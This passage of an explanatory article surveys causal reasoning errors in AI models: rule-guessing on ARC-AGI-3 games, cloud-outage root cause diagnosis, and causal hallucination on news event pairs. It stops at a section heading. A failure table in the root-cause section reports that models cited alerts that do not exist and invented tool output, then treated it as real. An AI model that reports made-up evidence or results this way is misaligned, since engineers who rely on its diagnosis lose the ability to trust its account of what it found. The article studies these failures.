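In ls20, the player follows a path to a target square and must match its colour, shape and rotation before running out of energy, as *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo* explains. GPT-5.5's reasoning included a guess that the game was Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes this reasoning: "The central object might be the ball."

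That sentence is a tentative guess, which is a reasonable place to start. A few key presses can also test it, because in Breakout the paddle moves only sideways and the ball keeps moving whatever the player does. ARC Prize criticizes the models for then building a complete theory of the game on a visual likeness and spending their actions looking for features the game didn't have. The rules they used are correct for Breakout, much as serving the smallest demand first works at a checkout, but the models were wrong to apply them to ls20.

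### Winning a level with the wrong rule

The third failure is the hardest to notice from outside, because the model wins at first. The game ka59 has two characters and two target outlines. Opus completed the first level in 37 actions, wrongly believing that clicking a spot teleported the active character there. The second level required the player to match shapes and push things, but Opus turned its theory into "click each target to fill it". It never recovered, and it scored 2.04% on the game.

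The analysis doesn't spell out what a click really does in ka59, but it mentions that the player can switch to the second character, so a click probably does that. If the game highlights the active character, the highlight would jump from one to the other, which could easily look like teleportation. Two cheap tests would separate these rules:

| Test | If a click teleports the active character | If a click switches characters |
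|---|---|---|
| Click an empty cell | The character appears there | Nothing moves |
| Click the other character, then press a direction key | The same character as before moves | The other character moves |

Winning the first level was not a test of this kind, since the same clicks won under either rule. A small calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if clicks teleport ÷ chance of the result if clicks switch)

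Suppose a model is 90% confident in teleportation and 10% in switching, which is odds of 9 to 1. If its sequence of clicks had a 90% chance of winning under either rule, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the win should leave its confidence in teleportation at 90%. Now suppose it clicks an empty cell and nothing moves. If that result has a 5% chance under teleportation and a 95% chance under switching, the odds should fall to 9 × 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.47, which is 32% confidence.

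Opus got contrary evidence in the second level, where clicking the targets failed to fill them, but it kept clicking. The traffic controller in LLMLight could not have detected such a failure because its prompt contained no record of earlier choices, whereas Opus had a list of its own moves.

A model can also clear a level with the right rule and lose that rule afterwards. In ar25, where objects move as mirror images of each other, Opus cleared the first level after recognising the mirrored movement at step 4. In the second level, it discovered the new rule it needed at step 227, that the mirror line could move, but then turned to invented rules about punching holes and flipping objects.

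### Clinging to a wrong rule and failing to settle on a right one

According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 worked out what the controls did more quickly than GPT-5.5, but it tended to adopt a false rule and act on it with confidence, as in cn04 and ka59. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but it did not turn that idea into a plan. In ar25, it named the mirror effect and then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59, it correctly identified the two targets and the second character but did not act on this.

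Opus needed to look for a result that would contradict its rule. GPT-5.5 instead needed to pick its best guess and play by it for a few moves, because it could not test a rule without acting on it.

The two habits can also occur together. ARC Prize's June 2026 thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Opus 4.8 cleared three levels of the game dc22 and then spent about 490 actions on the fourth. It went through five theories that contradicted one another, repeating identical clicks in between.

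According to the same thread, Opus 4.7 needed 136 actions to finish the first level of ar25 and never stated the mirror rule, whereas according to the May analysis it read the game correctly at step 4. The two accounts may describe different runs. If they describe the same one, somebody misread the reasoning, which is easy to do when a model writes down many half-formed ideas. The broad contrast between the models is probably sound, but it depends on similar interpretations of their reasoning.

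### What the models could remember

GPT-5.5's indecision may have had a simpler cause. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official test software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software dropped the oldest moves as well.

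OpenAI reran the public games with its newer GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping the model's reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings like these as fair. ARC Prize now reports results from both setups. The *standard* setup carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the *adapted* one (the "Provider Adapter") also preserves its reasoning.

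A model that has to work out the game again at every turn will naturally reopen questions it had settled. According to the June thread, GPT and Gemini models often replied with only an action under the original prompt, which left them no notes to carry forward. Missing notes can't explain everything in the May analysis, because GPT-5.5's reasoning there came from separate runs in which ARC Prize asked it to explain how it interpreted the game, and it probably kept fuller notes in those runs. Still, some of what looks like an inability to commit to a rule may have been forgetting. An engineer who sees a controller switch rules at every step should check what it can remember before blaming its reasoning.

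### From under 1% to 100%

These are scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses for its official results:

| Tested in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
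| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapted scores for November are in ARC Prize's *Results*. The standard score for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from ARC Prize's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz gives Fable 5.2's 79% in another November post, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

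Memory explains much of the gap between the two columns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning it used. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extended reasoning.

Memory can't explain the rise within the standard column, from under 1% to 79%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes that model's results as a sign of strong logical reasoning, and the foundation's notes on several of the newer models also describe unusually exact theories. After only five frames of ar25, Opus 4.8 wrote that one object had moved three cells left, another had moved three cells right, and the two were reflections about column 31. Opus 5 wrote equations for the reflections. GPT-6 Astra kept notes in its own shorthand on where things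 were, what each control did, and the order of its next moves. A rule as precise as "reflection about column 31" predicts exactly where an object will land, so one move can refute it. "Click each target to fill it" was also easy to refute, but many of the earlier theories, such as "this is something like Breakout", were too vague to refute clearly.

### Checking a rule against moves already made

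Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested a system in which the model writes its theory of the game as a Python simulation. The system can replay every recorded move through the simulation and compare the predicted screen with the real one. For ka59, a simulation with the teleportation rule would put the character on the clicked cell, and the first recorded click that did something else would expose the error. The check uses no additional game actions. Rodionov points out that a mismatch is concrete evidence against the rule, but a match shows only that the rule fits the moves made so far. In the first level of ka59, an untested rule could still have survived if all the recorded clicks fit it.

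Rodionov compared this system with three simpler ones, including one that kept its theory as ordinary text. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the system with replay checks scored highest in all four comparisons, though sometimes narrowly and with much more computing. It also had ready-made templates that the others lacked, so the checks may not fully explain its higher scores. Using a stronger model or more reasoning often mattered more than the choice of system. The later GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, completed every public level with the text-only system and took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

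An earlier paper, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), reports that GPT-5.5 finished 15 of the 25 public games with a similar system and scored 58%. This score isn't directly comparable to its 0.43%, because the public games are easier and GPT-5.5 had code and files to work with. But the gap is so large that GPT-5.5's failures in the spring can't all have come from an inability to work out the rules.

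GPT-6 Astra has since built such checks without templates. When ARC Prize ran it with coding tools on a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what it observed.

### How far the improvement carries over

Developers could also have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was the first Claude model Anthropic developed after the format became public. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

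A model that states the rules before its first move can't have learned them from that game. It recognised the type of game, as GPT-5.5 tried to do with Breakout, and this time the guess was right. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak result may be an isolated lapse. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains, though far smaller ones than on ARC-AGI-3. Neither point shows how a model would handle a system unlike anything in its training.

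A high score is also only indirect evidence that a model's rules are correct. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that learned nothing but solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels in a preview version of the benchmark. It kept a map of the screens it had reached and the actions it had tried, and with no theory of the games it easily beat the language models of the time, which had wrong ones. Exploration without a theory doesn't explain the performance of GPT-6 Astra, which used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It's hard to be that efficient without a working grasp of the rules, even if some of the rules it wrote down were wrong in ways that didn't affect its play.

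The games also make false rules unusually easy to catch. ARC Prize describes them as deterministic and closed-ended, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and one failed prediction is enough to show that a rule is wrong. The effect appears on the next screen, and the player can restart a level after a bad experiment. At a traffic light, by contrast, ordinary variation in arrivals can hide the effect of a single bad choice, and the operator of an overflowing tank can't start over. Marcus, who has long argued for models that build explicit pictures of the world, welcomed the result in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but called the robustness of this ability the key open question.

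Some current models also still score low. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%, both tested in October 2026. Smaller models like these are a natural choice for a controller that has to make thousands of decisions a day at low cost.

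## Cloud outages: unsupported causal links in fault diagnosis

A player of ARC-AGI-3 can test a causal rule by making a move, but an engineer fixing a broken online shop mostly has to reason backwards from records of what happened. Such a shop typically runs as many small programs, called microservices, that depend on one another. When one fails, the programs that rely on it start failing too, and alerts come in from all over the system. *Root cause analysis* means finding the fault that started the failures. An engineer who blames the wrong program will restart something that was working and leave the fault in place.

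In a January 2026 study of six open models, first guesses named both the right component and the right fault type in at most 31% of cases on one system and 3.5% on another. Most runs contained at least one causal link that the evidence did not support. Models tested since then are much better at finding the faulty component but still make many mistakes about how the fault spread.

### When the loudest alert is a symptom

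*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one outage in a demonstration shop. Customers use a front end that calls a cart service, which calls an inventory service to check stock. The fault was that the inventory service's network address no longer led to any running copy of the service.

| Service | Errors | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Passes on errors from the cart | |
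| Cart | Error rate rises from 0.017 to 0.325 | "Connection refused" appears in 609 log lines, up from 43 |
| Inventory | None | Requests fall from about 1,450 a minute to zero |

The cart produces the most noticeable alerts because its calls to inventory fail. Inventory looks healthy because it receives no requests, so none can fail. Restarting the cart would not help, since its next call to inventory would also fail. Correcting the address would stop the errors in both the cart and the front end.

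Several automatic methods missed this. Two statistical methods rank measurements by how sharply they rise, and both put inventory's falling request count second to last out of 373. Two published diagnosis agents running on GPT-6 Luna, a mid-priced OpenAI model, identified the cart as the cause. One followed a fixed procedure that didn't include reading the logs. The other traced calls down the chain and stopped at the cart, because inventory was no longer receiving any calls to trace. When the same model could choose its own searches, it found the refused connections in the cart's log, checked inventory's traffic and identified inventory as the cause.

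### Six models and 300 faults

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested a model's reasoning separately from its ability to process data. The study used records of 152 faults in MicroSS, a test system with 24 components, and 148 faults in Online Boutique, a demonstration shop with 60 components. Each record had a single fault, such as a missing file or lost network packets. Conventional software had already reduced the raw data to a list of alerts. The models also had a dependency graph, a map of which components call one another and which machine each one runs on.

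The six models ranged from Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, to Command R+, with 104 billion. The others were two sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 3.3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Riddell and colleagues chose open models because companies may not want to send data about their systems to an outside provider. They ran the models in three set-ups:

- **Straight-Shot:** the model receives all the alerts and the whole graph, and answers in one pass.
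- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and looking things up in the graph.
- **Plan-and-Execute:** the model writes a plan, carries out the steps and revises the plan as it goes.

DeepSeek-R1 was tested only in the first because it could not use the lookup tools. There were 48,000 runs in total, some of which left out one kind of alert.

In each run the model gave three ranked hypotheses. Each named a component, a type of fault and a path along which the fault had spread, with a justification. *Location accuracy* is the share of faults for which the component is right, and *type accuracy* the share for which the type is right. *Hypothesis accuracy* requires both in the same hypothesis. These are the scores for the first guesses of Qwen 3 (32B), the strongest model overall:

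| System | Set-up | Location | Type | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroSS | Straight-Shot | 36% | 42% | 31% |
| MicroSS | ReAct | 35% | 41% | 29% |
| MicroSS | Plan-and-Execute | 29% | 38% | 24% |
| MicroSS | Random guessing | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Online Boutique | Straight-Shot | 7% | 8% | 1.9% |
| Online Boutique | ReAct | 10% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Online Boutique | Plan-and-Execute | 9% | 8% | 2.4% |
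| Online Boutique | Random guessing | 2% | 7% | 0.1% |

The combined score matters most for repairs. If a model correctly traces an outage to the inventory service but misdiagnoses the fault as a lack of memory, an engineer may add memory without fixing the broken address.

Investigating step by step brought little benefit, and the two smallest models usually failed to finish under Plan-and-Execute. More evidence sometimes lowered accuracy, which typically improved without the traces, which record the calls between programs. Riddell and colleagues found that models concentrated on these calls and overlooked other connections, such as two programs sharing a machine.

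They also checked whether each proposed path existed in the graph. On Online Boutique, Llama 3.3 with ReAct had a valid path among its three guesses in 73% of runs, but the right component and type in only 1.7%. A path in the graph shows that a fault could have spread that way, not that it did.

### Sixteen kinds of reasoning failure

To classify the mistakes, Riddell and colleagues read 30 outputs and drafted categories for recurring problems. In each of seven further rounds, a human and a language model both labelled 20 new outputs, and the researchers revised the definitions. GPT-5, which was not one of the models tested, then labelled 3,073 runs.

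Two of the researchers checked 30 of these and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1. But a failure that occurs in 5% of runs would appear only once or twice in a sample of 30, so the check provides little evidence about the rarer categories. GPT-5 was also given the correct diagnosis. It was told not to mark a failure just because the answer was wrong, but knowing the correct diagnosis may still have made some arguments look weaker.

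The percentages below are the share of runs in which GPT-5 marked each failure.

| Failure | What the model does | Straight-Shot | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | Relies on evidence too weak for the claim | 85.3% | 85.1% | 69.8% |
| **Unsupported causal link** | Claims a cause that neither the alerts nor the graph support | 83.9% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| Fabricated evidence | Cites an alert that does not exist | 51.8% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
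| Unjustified precision | Blames one copy of a program without evidence against that copy | 37.7% | 29.4% | 24.3% |
| Misread metric | Gets the meaning or direction of a measurement wrong | 31.1% | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Arbitrary selection | Picks some alerts and ignores stronger ones | 27.9% | 36.2% | 34.3% |
| **Wrong order in time** | Names a cause that came after its effect | 26.3% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
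| Contradiction | Makes incompatible statements | 14.6% | 15.4% | 27.9% |
| Confused source | Blames the component that reported the problem | 13.5% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
| Invalid inference | Commits a logical fallacy | 11.6% | 21.4% | 20.2% |
| Arithmetic error | Miscalculates | 5.2% | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| **Anchoring** | Settles early on one hypothesis | 3.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% |
| Excessive speculation | Speculates instead of checking | 0.3% | 22.2% | 20.9% |
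| Failure to update | Keeps a claim after evidence refutes it | 0.1% | 4.7% | 12.7% |
| Repetition | Repeats itself without progress | 0.0% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Simulated results | Invents a tool's output and treats it as real | 0.0% | 7.1% | 5.6% |

The University of Waterloo's project page *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis* lists insufficient and fabricated evidence as the most common failures. By these figures, however, unsupported causal links were much more common than fabricated evidence.

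### Unsupported links, wrong order and anchoring

GPT-5's instructions define an unsupported causal link as a claim that X caused Y without adequate evidence, or by a mechanism that needs a connection missing from the graph. In their example, a model's diagnosis is that heavy disk use on a machine called node-6 slowed down a shipping program because the program runs on node-6, but the graph shows that it doesn't. The general rule behind this claim, that a busy disk can slow the programs on its machine, is true. The mistake is about where the program runs, and checking the graph would reveal it.

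Other unsupported links can't be corrected so simply. If the program did run on node-6, the explanation would fit the graph, but someone would still have to find out whether the disk caused the slowdown. The instructions allow plausible speculation that fits the alerts and the graph, so the high rates don't come from penalizing every unproven idea.

The rates exaggerate how often an individual claim was unsupported, because each run had three hypotheses and one unsupported link in any of them was enough to mark the whole run. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models often came up with a second and third explanation just because the task required them. The lower rate under Plan-and-Execute is also ambiguous, because a run that breaks down before giving any hypotheses contains no causal links to mark.

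Errors in time order are easier to check. In the example of this failure, a model blames a database backup that started at 12:20 for memory problems that began at 12:15. A program can compare the two times and reject the claim. Alert times need more care, because an alert records when a monitor detected a problem, which may be later than when the problem began. If the monitor on the true cause is slow, the first alert may come from a symptom.

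Anchoring means settling on one cause without considering others. For example, a model decides at once that the problem is high memory use and never considers the network or the disk, despite alerts about both. Under the instructions, anchoring counts only if the model had an opportunity to explore, which probably explains part of the low rate in Straight-Shot. A model that anchors may have the right answer, but it has skipped the comparison that would show this.

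### Which failures went with wrong answers

Riddell and colleagues compared how often models were right when a failure was present and when it was absent:

risk difference = P(correct | failure present) − P(correct | failure absent)

relative risk = P(correct | failure present) ÷ P(correct | failure absent)

In a made-up example, if models are right in 10% of runs with anchoring and 30% without it, the risk difference is −20 percentage points and the relative risk is one third.

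Anchoring, repetition, arbitrary selection and failure to update were most clearly associated with wrong answers. When one of them was present, accuracy was at least 15 points lower, and a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. Unsupported causal links and events placed in the wrong order were not in this group, and both ranked near the neutral end for fault location.

Unsupported causal links still do harm, but the counting method hides some of it. Suppose a model correctly identifies inventory as the source of the fault in its first hypothesis, but in its third it blames the cart, based on a link that doesn't exist. The run counts both as correct and as containing an unsupported link. Two failures, insufficient evidence and confused source, were even associated with more correct answers, which Riddell and colleagues attribute to this overlap.

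Preventing anchoring might improve accuracy by less than 15 points, because a difficult fault could make a model both more likely to fixate on one idea and more likely to be wrong. Testing this would require changing how the model searches and rerunning it on the same faults.

### One outage and outages in general

"The cart caused this outage" is a claim about one past event. It implies that if the cart had been working properly, the outage would not have happened. "The service with the most errors is the one at fault" is a general rule that a model could apply to every outage. Either can be false without the other:

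- A full disk really can stop a database, but a model may blame a full disk for an outage in which the disk was half empty. The rule is true and the claim about this outage is false.
- A model that always blames the noisiest service will be right whenever the fault happens to be there. Its rule is false and its claim about that outage is true.

In the January study, each explanation concerned a single outage, and GPT-5 compared it with the alerts and the graph for that fault. Nobody asked the models how such systems fail in general, or checked whether a model repeated the same mistake across outages. The rate of 60% to 84% therefore does not measure false causal rules like ChatGPT-3.5's claim about the emptiest lanes.

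Some of the mistakes suggest a false rule. In one GPT-5 example, the model treats falling memory use as a sign of a memory leak, although a leak makes memory use rise. The error may come from a false rule about leaks or from misreading the word "down" in the alert. Asking the model what a leak does to memory use would help distinguish the two explanations.

Better evidence comes from mistakes that recur across outages. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 154 runs in which an agent had named the wrong service, 50 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 with Qwen3.5-Plus. In 30% of the Sonnet runs and 44% of the Qwen runs, the agent had treated silence or missing data as a sign of health. In 42% of the Sonnet runs and 33% of the Qwen runs, it had trusted the most prominent signal without asking whether it was a symptom. An agent that made either mistake would probably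 rule out the inventory service and name the cart service as the cause. The percentages suggest that models make these mistakes only some of the time, just as ChatGPT-3.5 probably did not apply its traffic rule at every intersection.

### Right service, wrong path

The low scores from January are out of date. In October 2026, Bi and colleagues tested newer models on 90 faults from eight public collections, including the one that supplied the Online Boutique faults. In simple set-ups, three mid-priced models ranked the right component first in an average of 65% to 77% of cases, and the best single run, with GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 88.9%. Agents with more elaborate, partly fixed procedures averaged 16% to 53%. Switching from GPT-6 Luna to Sol added 14 to 18 percentage points, while making either model reason for longer added only 2 to 4.

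These scores are for the component alone, and a model can name the right one with a wrong account of what happened. Lu and colleagues measured this by tracing how faults had spread in 500 outages and comparing the result with each agent's account. One score compares the services named, and another compares the causal links between them:

link score = 2 × links in both accounts ÷ (links in the agent's account + links in the true account)

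Suppose the fault spread from inventory to the cart to the front end, and an agent says it spread from inventory to the front end to the cart. The agent has named the right three services and the right starting point, but neither of its links is correct, so its link score is 0.

With the same agent software, Sonnet 4.6 found the faulty service in 90.0% of outages and Qwen3.5-Plus in 79.2%. But in the outages they diagnosed correctly, their accounts of the causal links were about equally accurate, with average link scores of 0.67 and 0.66. A wrong link may do no harm if the engineer repairs the right service anyway. It matters more when the engineer relies on the explanation to decide whether to trust the diagnosis.

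### Supplying the graph and checking each link

Giving models the dependency graph did not eliminate unsupported causal links in the January study. With the whole graph in the prompt, 84% of runs still contained at least one. When models had to look up information themselves, some skipped this step. Qwen 3 (4B) explored the graph in only 23.4% of its ReAct runs.

Lu and colleagues instead made agents check their claims. In 54% of the failed runs they examined with Sonnet and 68% with Qwen, the agent had never tested the link it proposed between two services. Their system, DiagGuard, adds one safeguard to tie the diagnosis to evidence and another to verify the diagnosis. They tested it on two sets of outages they had not used to develop their list of failures. The share of correct first answers rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points across all combinations of model and agent, and the listed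 failures became less common.

This is stronger evidence than the correlations in the January study, because Lu and colleagues changed the agents' procedure and observed the result. However, most of the combinations were tested on only 57 outages, where a gain of 3.5 points is two more correct answers. The safeguards also rely on existing records. They can confirm that cart's calls to inventory failed, but they don't test whether repairing inventory makes cart recover.

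### Replaying a failure with one step corrected

Counterfactual replay comes closer to such a test. One corrects a suspected cause, runs the events again and sees whether the failure disappears. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, use a version of this idea to diagnose failures in teams of AI agents, where the record is a series of messages instead of server data. Their system first builds a graph of how the steps depend on one another. It adds a link from one step to another only if three conditions hold:

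1. The first step came earlier.
2. Without it, the second would not have happened.
3. Its presence is enough to make the second plausible.

The system then corrects the record up to a suspected step and leaves the rest unchanged. If the predicted outcome moves closer to the right answer, the system treats that step as a more likely cause of the failure. On a public set of failed agent runs, this method improved accuracy in finding the decisive step by up to 8.27% over earlier methods.

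Conditions like these would need some changes for cloud outages. If two faults are each enough to bring down the cart, removing only one would not have prevented the failure, so the second condition rejects both. The method also requires the correct final answer, which the users of a failed agent team may not have.

A more basic limit is that the replay is only a language model's prediction of what would have happened after the correction. If the model applies the false rule that a quiet service must be healthy, it may predict that repairing inventory would have made no difference, and the replay will seem to confirm the rule.

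In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) also study failed AI agents and warn that models reading raw records confuse correlated symptoms with causes. Without extra structure, the best model they tried, GPT-5.1, diagnosed only 18.15% of failures correctly. Their system, AgentScope, turns the record into a graph and checks it against explicit conditions, such as whether each action matches the reasoning before it. It reached between 28% and 54% on their new collection of failures, but many of its checks also depend on a language model's judgement. An engineer at the shop could avoid that dependence by breaking inventory's address in a test copy of the system and checking whether the cart starts to fail.

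## Event pairs in text: seeing causes where there are none

Models' diagnoses of cloud outages often included causal links that the alerts did not support. Researchers in text analysis have measured a similar tendency with much simpler material, by asking a model whether one event in a news story caused another. Many models answer yes far too often. The established term for asserting a causal link between two events that have none is *causal hallucination*.

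In 2023, GPT-4 correctly classified 95% of the causal event pairs in one collection of news stories but only 41% of the non-causal pairs. A tendency to label pairs as causal can explain invented links, but it does not by itself explain ChatGPT-3.5's error about the emptiest lanes, because green lights do affect traffic and the model was wrong about which one would help most.

### Judging a pair of events

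Researchers call the task *event causality identification*. The model receives a passage and two events from it, and answers yes or no. Here are two examples:

- An earthquake hit southern Iran, killing at least 10 people and injuring many others. Is there a causal relationship between "earthquake" and "injuring"? The correct answer is yes.
- A lawyer argued that an actress should be allowed to stay at a treatment centre until a judge approves her placement. Is there a causal relationship between "argued" and "approves"? The correct answer is no, because nothing in the sentence suggests that the argument will lead to the approval.

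Some of the official answers are debatable. *SERE* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sentence about a man's booking into a county jail and his later release on bail. The official answer is that the two events have no causal relationship. A model answered that they do, on the grounds that the booking made bail possible. The model's answer is sensible if a cause is anything without which the later event would not have happened.

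The task uses a narrower idea of cause, which depends on what the passage states or implies. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026), a survey of this research, calls it "semantic causality" and separates it from questions about what an action would do. Some apparent hallucinations may therefore be disagreements about what "cause" means.

### GPT-4 and its predecessors

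Gao, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*, tested four OpenAI models. These are their accuracies on EventStoryLine, the collection of news stories, with an older and much smaller model, BERT, for comparison:

| Model | Causal pairs | Non-causal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 80.0% | 43.1% |
| text-davinci-003 | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 80.2% | 54.4% |
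| GPT-4 | 94.7% | 41.4% |
| BERT, trained on this task | 59.5% | 83.6% |

BERT leaned the other way because most of the pairs it had trained on were non-causal.

When few event pairs are causal, the false links a model asserts can far outnumber the real ones. On another collection, Causal-TimeBank, GPT-4 classified 97.4% of causal pairs and 39.1% of non-causal pairs correctly. One version of that collection has 298 causal and 7,358 non-causal pairs. At those rates, GPT-4 would find about 290 real links and assert about 4,480 false ones, so only about 6% of the links it asserted would be real.

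Multiple-choice tests had hidden this problem. In one question, a model reads that a man fell unconscious and must choose whether the cause was an assailant striking him in the head or taking his wallet. GPT-4 got 98.1% of such questions right. When Gao and colleagues asked about each option separately, it accepted 97.9% of the real causes and effects but rejected only 38.5% of the wrong ones. It could tell which option was more plausible, but it often accepted both.

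Gao and colleagues also read the reasoning that three models wrote for 100 wrong answers each. Of GPT-4's errors, 45 came from inventing conditions that the passage did not support, and only 9 from incorrect common-sense knowledge. A false causal rule would fit best in the second group. One answer shown in the paper concerns a gunman who walked into his former office, shot three people and fled. The model wrote that people flee from intimidating situations, and that walking into the office was the intimidating situation. The general rule is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the gunman.

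### The Causal Hallucination Rate

Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, introduced a score for this bias, the Causal Hallucination Rate (CHR):

CHR = accuracy on causal pairs − accuracy on non-causal pairs

Suppose a model answers questions about 30 pairs:

| | Answers yes | Answers no | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 causal pairs | 9 | 1 | 90% |
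| 20 non-causal pairs | 12 | 8 | 40% |

Its CHR is 90 − 40 = 50. A model that always answers yes scores 100, and one that always answers no scores −100. Answering by coin toss gives a CHR of about 0, so a low score doesn't show that a model can recognise causes. Zhao and Yan therefore also report the mean of the two accuracies, which is 65% in this example and 50% for coin tossing.

The paper focuses mainly on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, which take little compute to run. The table shows results on EventStoryLine before and after training two such models on selected reasoning. The last two columns follow from the first two, since each accuracy is the mean plus or minus half the CHR.

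| Model | CHR | Mean accuracy | Causal pairs | Non-causal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before | 83.54 | 52.97% | 94.7% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, after | 6.26 | 66.00% | 69.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama3.2-1B, before | 76.43 | 55.58% | 93.8% | 17.4% |
| Llama3.2-1B, after | 9.14 | 63.44% | 68.0% | 58.9% |

Before training, both models classified nearly every event pair as causal. After training, they were far better at rejecting false links, but they also missed about 30% of real ones, up from about 5%. Their mean accuracy rose, which shows that they had become somewhat better at distinguishing real links from false ones, as well as less likely to classify a pair as causal.

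To produce the training material, Zhao and Yan had a large model write two worked examples, one causal and one non-causal. Llama3.1-8B followed these examples to reason about thousands of other event pairs, and Zhao and Yan kept only the reasoning that reached the right answer. Llama3.1-8B then rewrote this reasoning in its own words and was trained on the result.

Training on longer explanations lowered the CHR more. In preliminary tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B started with a CHR of 84.55. Training on reasoning that averaged 242 tokens lowered it to 59.79, while averages of 317 and 482 tokens lowered it to 34.68 and 30.60. Training on a rewritten version of the longest set lowered it further, to 24.42. A different model wrote the shortest set, so length may not account for the whole difference. In the main experiment, training on the bare answers "yes" and "no" lowered the CHR only to 66.67.

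The improvement carried over to other texts. On Causal-TimeBank, the trained Qwen model's CHR was 11.37, compared with 84.55 for the untrained model. Zhao and Yan also tried to mislead the trained model by putting the wrong answer to every question in the prompt, but its mean accuracy on EventStoryLine fell only from 66.00% to 63.08%.

### Larger and newer models

Zhao and Yan report a CHR of 60.59 for Llama3.1-8B, 60.27 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 53.30 for GPT-4. The trained small models are much less biased, but the paper overstates their accuracy advantage over GPT-4. It gives GPT-4's mean accuracy as 51.40%, which matches the accuracy that Gao and colleagues reported in 2023 over all pairs, a large majority of which were non-causal. The mean of GPT-4's two accuracies is 68.05%, slightly above the trained Qwen model's 66.00%.

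The bias doesn't always shrink as models improve. In the 2023 results, GPT-4 had a wider gap between its two accuracies than any of its predecessors. Hao and colleagues found the same tendency in two models from 2024. On EventStoryLine, GPT-4o-mini recognised 82.9% of the causal pairs, but only 28.4% of its "yes" answers were correct. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 80.8% and 24.0%.

SERE, a proposed remedy, shows the model two solved examples with a similar structure to the new question, one causal and one non-causal. This raised the share of GPT-4o-mini's yes answers that were correct to 48.3%, but the share of causal pairs it recognised fell to 51.5%. That may be a good trade where false links are harmful, but in a control task missing a real link can be just as harmful. A model that overlooks the effect of a valve, for example, may leave it open.

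Some models have the opposite bias, which Zhao and colleagues call "causal neglect". They describe research in which Qwen models refused to infer a causal link from adequate evidence. But Qwen3-30B-A3B's high CHR on EventStoryLine shows that this is not a fixed trait of the Qwen family. All these scores are for models released by 2025, so they don't show how strong the bias toward seeing false causes is in the leading models of late 2026.

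### Mistaking the first event for the cause

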